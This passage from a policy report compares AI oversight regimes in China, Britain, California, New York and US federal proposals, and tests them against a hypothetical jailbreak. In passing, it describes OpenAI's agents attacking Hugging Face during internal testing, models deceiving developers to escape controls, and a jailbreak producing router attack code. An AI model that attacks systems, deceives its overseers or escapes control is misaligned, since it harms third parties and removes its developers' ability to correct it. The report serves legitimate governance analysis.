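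The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese politics and history. A similar national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

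These tests have little to do with what makes a system high-impact. A 90 per cent pass rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a model that gave usable answers to one in ten questions about building a biological weapon would be very dangerous. The 2024 standard lists malware, biological weapons and models that deceive people as concerns for developers to watch, but does not include them in the 31 tested risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control in more detail, but it is only guidance.

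China has shown that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for clearance while the industry stays competitive, which is some evidence against the claim that any prior review would cripple AI development. China's experience is weak evidence that such review makes frontier models safer. The same procedure can also easily serve censorship, since a government that can refuse a filing because a chatbot helps with cyberattacks could use the same power to block one that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

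The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they also leave out research and internal use. They appear not to cover a company that publishes model weights without running such a service. The filing system has not stopped Chinese developers from publishing some of the world's most capable open-weight models, though the export licences Beijing proposed in October 2026 might do so.

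### British testing by agreement

Britain has no law requiring developers of frontier models to test them, report on them or delay their release. UK AISI relies on developers' permission to examine their models. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies building the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to do so.

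British ministers can block some takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, and general laws on data protection, online safety and computer crime also apply to AI. None of these laws was written to let an official examine a new model and block its release. If UK AISI found that a model could help someone attack the power grid, ministers would have to persuade the company not to release it.

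UK AISI's testers may find it easier to get access to models because the institute cannot fine anyone. In her paper for RUSI, Hurel observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, and anything it finds could become evidence against them. A developer risks less by showing UK AISI an unfinished model. This would be a good reason to keep testers separate from the officials who punish companies, though separation doesn't help when a developer refuses to be tested. Hurel adds that nobody has agreed on how much access outside testers need. The EU code asks only for "appropriate" access.

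Britain also depends on American developers and on the US government, as British customers found in June when they lost access to Fable 5 overnight. A British licensing law could keep a model off the British market, but it could not guarantee that UK AISI would see the model first.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

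Unlike many other rules, the law covers some internal deployment. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Officials would learn of a danger before any public release, though perhaps weeks after staff had begun using the model.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls also counts if it does so in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI would have had to report something like it depends on how one interprets the deception criterion. The EU code's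 category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits such an attack much better.

SB 53 also penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but a company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year. The maximum under the EU's act is 3 per cent of annual revenue.

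New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. As Just Security notes, neither state's law lets a regulator halt a deployment or requires particular safeguards. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models.

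Two other California bills concern oversight of those who check AI developers. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the attorney general to designate private organisations that would certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal for AI auditors to register with the state. Neither proposal would have required developers to get certified before releasing a system.

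### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can replace state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption, but it has not yet done so for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

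The administration followed with a national policy framework in March 2026. Just Security criticises it for seeking to override state regulation while discouraging Congress from overseeing frontier AI development. If Congress adopted the framework, developers could lose their duties in California and New York without gaining equivalent federal ones. For now, California's SB 53 remains in force, and developers must also prepare for New York's law.

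## Which institutions could share the decision?

In 2026, lawmakers, companies and think tanks published many plans for sharing the release decision, but Congress had passed none of them by late November. The plans differ over who examines a model, whether the examiner can stop its release, and what happens when the examiner is late or wrong. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a review needs published thresholds, fixed time limits, understandable outcomes and someone accountable for them. Without these, she writes, the review depends on relationships between officials and companies.

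Among developers, OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, and Anthropic followed eight days later with its Advanced AI Framework. Rasser wants a new review agency, while Sexton's memo for Third Way proposes mandatory vetting by CAISI or licensed private auditors. In the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also rely on private auditors in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would assign the reviews to the NSA. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned plan from November, would station federal examiners inside the companies.

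| Proposal | Coverage | Evaluator | Power to block | Deadline | Appeal | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models, threshold undefined | CAISI, plus a yearly private audit | No | Developer may release if CAISI is late | No order to appeal | Test is tied to release |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 training operations, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Private evaluator, perhaps a government agency later | Yes, on four grounds | None for decisions | Fast court review, or a court decides first | Included in risk reports |
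| Rasser | Frontier models that raise security concerns | New agency | Yes, for a limited time | 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency | Courts | Main review is tied to release |
| Sexton | Frontier models, by training and capability | CAISI or licensed auditors | Yes | Blocks are temporary | None specified | Tests run throughout development |
| *The FRONTIER Act* | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for about five companies | Licensed auditor | Yes, by the commerce secretary | Auditor reports imminent danger within 72 hours | Ordinary lawsuit | Orders can reach models in development |
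| American AI Security Act | Models that Commerce defines | NSA | Yes, unless the review is late | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Ordinary lawsuit | Depends on Commerce's rules |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The most advanced models | Resident federal examiners | Not stated | None for reviews | None specified | Yes |

An ordinary lawsuit here means one under the Administrative Procedure Act, which can take months.

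### Reviews with a deadline

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate a frontier model before release. It could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Officials could still use the results to warn the owners of vulnerable systems or press the developer for better safeguards. But Khan points out that the requirement's strength depends on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could staff three reviews at once and five developers submitted models in the same month, two could be released before anyone in government had examined them.

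Khan notes that some of the necessary tests do not exist yet, including any accepted measure of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it measures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the Hugging Face breach, also asks governments to require developers, and the businesses that host or deploy their models, to secure the systems they control.

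The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, also lets a developer release its model if the government misses its deadline. Developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Until the deadline passes, the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, so a recommendation it could not carry out would in effect keep the model off the market.

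This deadline protects developers from an indefinite wait, but it also rewards those that hand over information slowly, so the review period should start only when reviewers have everything they need. The bill also requires a new review after a substantial modification. That could catch a change like the one Anthropic made to Mythos Preview in the spring, but it could also delay an urgent repair by a month or two unless the Commerce Department's rules exempted repairs.

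The strictest bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and developers would need its authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models. Delays at the department would block releases rather than let them proceed, even for models that nobody considered dangerous. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill, called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would also permanently prohibit systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations.

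### Anthropic's four grounds for action

Anthropic's framework applies to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and meets one of two financial tests. A company that trained a model with twice that much computing would be exempt if it earned $100 million from AI and spent $300 million on research. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense.

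A covered developer would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would get the unredacted risk report and access to the company's most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review and say whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
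- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's review found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, forbid the company from deploying more covered models until it had corrected the violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic lists several ways to limit this power. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. That would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, but if the NSA had secret evidence that a hostile group was exploiting a model, officials could not act on it until the developer or its evaluator had reported a significant risk. Another option would require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders or a faster hearing in an emergency.

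Anthropic is more tentative in this framework than its chief executive was in the essay he published with it. Amodei wrote that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if it fails to meet high safety standards, and compared the testing to that of aircraft. The framework refers to a way to "block or deter" deployment, and deterrence could mean only fines. Its evaluation requirement is also weaker than the aircraft comparison suggests. Developers must engage an evaluator "regularly", starting within six months of the law's enactment, and the evaluator reviews a risk report that may be published only every six months. A new model could therefore go on sale before any outsider had examined it, whereas regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers.

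By November Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrower power. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This list omits automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework.

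The draft would also override some state laws and bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. After the events of June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in both the court requirement and the limit on other agencies. Both would protect its competitors equally, though, and a judge would see the government's evidence before the model went offline. The harm threshold is more troubling, because an official who suspected a serious danger but could not yet estimate its size would have no lesser remedy to request from the judge.

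### A permanent agency

Rasser treats the evaluator and the authority to act on its findings as separate problems. Without that authority, officials have to improvise with export law, and without a trusted evaluator, they can act on claims that nobody has checked. He would solve both problems by building a new agency around CAISI's technical staff. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, its funding would be legally protected, and it would have to put its findings in writing. It would also accredit outside evaluators and work towards recognising allied countries' reviews.

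The usual review would happen before release and take 30 days, and the agency would keep its 72-hour emergency review for acute threats. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government, so a restriction could not continue without an independently validated finding and a written decision. A model that gave moderate help to people misusing it might go on sale only under certain conditions.

Sexton would have reviewers decide a harder question, whether a model is safe to release. A model that failed would stay off the public market, though any block would have to be temporary and reversible where possible. Reviewers would consult the intelligence agencies and publish as much of their reasoning as they could.

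The difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be. Under Rasser's plan the model would go ahead, because the government had not proved it dangerous. Sexton does not say who should get the benefit of the doubt. Reviewers might approve almost nothing if the developer had to prove safety, while some dangerous models would get through if the government had to prove danger without a good enough test.

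The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, focuses on emergencies. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Developers would report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

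Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not cover a similar breach. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. To be covered, a system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the earnings requirement would exempt a new model for months after release, because the model would have earned nothing the year before.

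### Licensed private evaluators

In a "regulatory market", the government sets the standards and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Amodei mentions this as an alternative to a government evaluator. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan included the idea in their June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft developed into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Both texts call the private evaluators Independent Verification Organizations.

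The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act's three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Larger developers must also register, publish a safety framework and have an annual audit. The thresholds for this middle tier are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The thresholds for the top tier are $5 billion and $10 billion, and developers in it must retain a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments. The post estimates that about five companies are in the top tier.

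Under the bill, the evaluator examines the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and response to risks. If the evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, who can suspend or restrict the model. *The FRONTIER Act* uses the same harm threshold as Anthropic's draft bill. Sexton criticises both the act and the earlier draft because neither requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. He adds that leaving the final decision to the secretary exposes it to the political pressure that private evaluators are supposed to avoid.

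Private evaluators may be able to hire and adapt faster than a government agency, and a president can't dismiss them, but the developers pay them. Suppose three licensed evaluators each have an independent 80 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous model. If officials assign one at random, the model has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the developer can try all three and use the most favourable answer, the chance rises to 49 per cent (1 − 0.8^3). Anthropic suggests rating evaluators, assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and paying them from a common fund. Without measures like these, adding evaluators to the market could weaken evaluation.

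Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Khan doubts that a private market for evaluation is necessary when there are only about five leading developers, because government examiners might start sooner and be more independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would begin with government examiners who check whether each developer's framework meets binding federal standards (ARI 2026). Accredited private evaluators would join only once their market was strong enough to resist capture. After a few years of doing the work themselves, government staff would also be better able to tell whether a private evaluator was doing it badly.

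Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single private body in July. It would be based on FINRA, which is funded by American financial firms and polices them under government supervision. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a board with a majority of independent experts, which would test models for hacking, biological and deception risks. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market, even if it was foreign or open-weight.

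A single body would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, and industry funding would let it pay better salaries than CAISI can. But it would depend heavily on the companies it judged, especially during the voluntary period. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably to the proposal. Hassabis did not explain how the body would make a Chinese developer submit a model whose weights Americans could download.

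### Examiners inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can watch dangerous tests as they happen, whereas someone who visits once a year will see the records the company has prepared. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic in September to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges are voluntary. Four days after Amodei's essay, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

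*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would make the examiners federal employees. It starts with a scale of hazard levels like those the US government uses for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. Each level would require safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The document names no author, so it is hard to judge whether anyone in Congress will take it up.

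Teams of examiners at the leading developers would then check during a model's development whether its safeguards matched its level. They would have full access to models and facilities but could not interfere in content moderation or business decisions. This is the most direct response to the summer's break-ins, most of which began in internal tests. An examiner who was reading the logs might have noticed OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face before the company did.

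Under the plan, examiners would "identify and address" risks, but it doesn't specify whether they could stop a test or a release if the company disagreed. Its liability proposals cover only military and intelligence work, where a contractor that concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could have to pay for the harm. Staffing would also be difficult, because six examiners at each of five companies would make a team of 30, nearly as many people as CAISI's whole budget could pay for. Examiners who spend years in a company's offices may also come to see its problems as the company does, so the government would need to rotate them.

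### Liability and insurance in place of review

Congress could also leave the release decision with the company but make it pay for more of the harm its systems cause. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers would be liable for harm from dangerous AI systems even if they had been careful, and they would have to carry insurance. After an accident that could have become a catastrophe, a court could make them pay extra damages for the risk they had taken.

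The extra damages address the problem that a company cannot pay for a disaster larger than its assets. Suppose a release carries a 10 per cent chance of a $200 million accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, and the developer can pay at most $100 billion. The catastrophe would leave $400 billion unpaid, and a 0.1 per cent chance of that is an expected shortfall of $400 million. If the court added $4 billion in damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would expect to pay that $400 million (10 per cent of $4 billion). It would then have a financial reason to consider the whole risk before releasing the model.

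This would not delay harmless models, and officials could not use it to hold back a company's product for political reasons. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not occurred, which is at least as hard as a reviewer's task. The extra damages in the example are 20 times the actual harm, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. And if the catastrophe happened before any smaller accident, courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the extra damages.

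Compulsory insurance would bring back a kind of review, because a developer could not release its model without an insurer. Insurers would then hold a veto, and unlike a public agency, they would not have to explain a refusal or treat competitors equally.

Most recent American proposals therefore use liability alongside other measures. OpenAI's blueprint keeps developers liable for severe harm, but Khan notes that it doesn't set out a workable legal standard for this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models in September. A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions, and a court would usually decide afterwards whether they had.

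### One jailbreak under four designs

Suppose a developer releases a model to the public. A week later, a rival reports a jailbreak that makes the model write a working attack on one brand of office router. The developer replies that free tools can already do this, and that the rival wants the model off the market.

The Frontier Model Forum has published a draft scale that could narrow this argument. It uses the same four measures as the severity scale Anthropic began drafting with other developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that each measure runs from zero to three, and that the gain in capability over existing tools matters most and limits the overall rating. Here the developer would claim a zero for capability and the rival perhaps a two. An independent tester could check these scores by giving the same task to other models and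 tools. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would decide. CAISI would have finished its evaluation before 1 March and could not withdraw the model. The developer could rely on its own tests and take as long as it liked, though it might face a lawsuit if someone later used the jailbreak to cause severe harm. The developer would have no order to appeal, and the rival could not appeal to anyone. Unless Congress also changed export law, the Commerce Department could try to intervene as it did in June.

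Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a federal judge. An outside evaluator that saw an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. But the case would probably never reach a judge, because an attack on one brand of router would be unlikely to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If Commerce disagreed, it would have to present evidence in court, where the developer could offer its comparison with free tools. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, and the losing side could appeal.

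Under Rasser's plan, the new agency would make the decision, and independent testers would have to validate its findings. If the agency considered the jailbreak minor, it could leave the model online and require only a repair and monitoring. If it saw a credible and acute threat, it could begin an emergency review on 8 March and issue a temporary order by 11 March. It would then have to publish a written decision within 30 days, by 10 April, or the order would lapse. The developer could challenge it in court.

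Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's own licensed evaluator would judge the report first. It would have to inform the commerce secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a catastrophe was imminent. The secretary could then suspend the model, relying largely on the evaluator's finding, and the developer would have to sue to lift the suspension. The evaluator would probably find no such danger in this jailbreak, so the secretary would not get involved.

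In three of the four designs, the model would stay online and no official could require the developer to fix it. Only Rasser's agency could impose a small remedy for a minor fault. The other plans' high thresholds protect developers from rivals' exaggerated reports, but they could let minor weaknesses accumulate until someone combined them.

The results would change if the jailbreak worked across many kinds of attack, including attacks on power grids. Rasser's agency, the judge and the commerce secretary could then all take the model offline, possibly within days, but OpenAI's blueprint would still leave the choice to the developer. If the developer had published the model's weights, none of the four could withdraw it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including stronger safeguards for irreversible releases,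 the power to stop a model and liability for harm.

### Where the bills stand

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Since then, members of both parties have introduced bills that would let officials stop a model.

| Proposal | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June, which led to the FRONTIER Act |
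| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House in July; sponsor has outlined changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee since July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee since September |
| American AI Security Act | Referred to two House committees in November |
| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Draft under negotiation in September |
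| Anthropic's bill | Private draft |

The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has since proposed federal safety standards, with independent audits to confirm that developers meet them before release. She could chair the committee from January.

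Lieu wants his kill-switch bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again. House Democrats have just elected him to their fourth-highest post. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper has proposed a special committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, opposes moving the subject out of his committee but told reporters that he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

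Supporters of a federal law still disagree about how far it should override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and replace only weaker ones, but a week later she had not published the revised text. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. Khan warns that if Congress overrides California's law before CAISI has working tests and standards, developers could spend years under neither system.

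President Trump could also veto a bill. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that an override would be hard at the current level of concern, unless Congress weakened the bill until it was of little use. He sees better prospects for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and perhaps kill switches, none of which would require a review before release.
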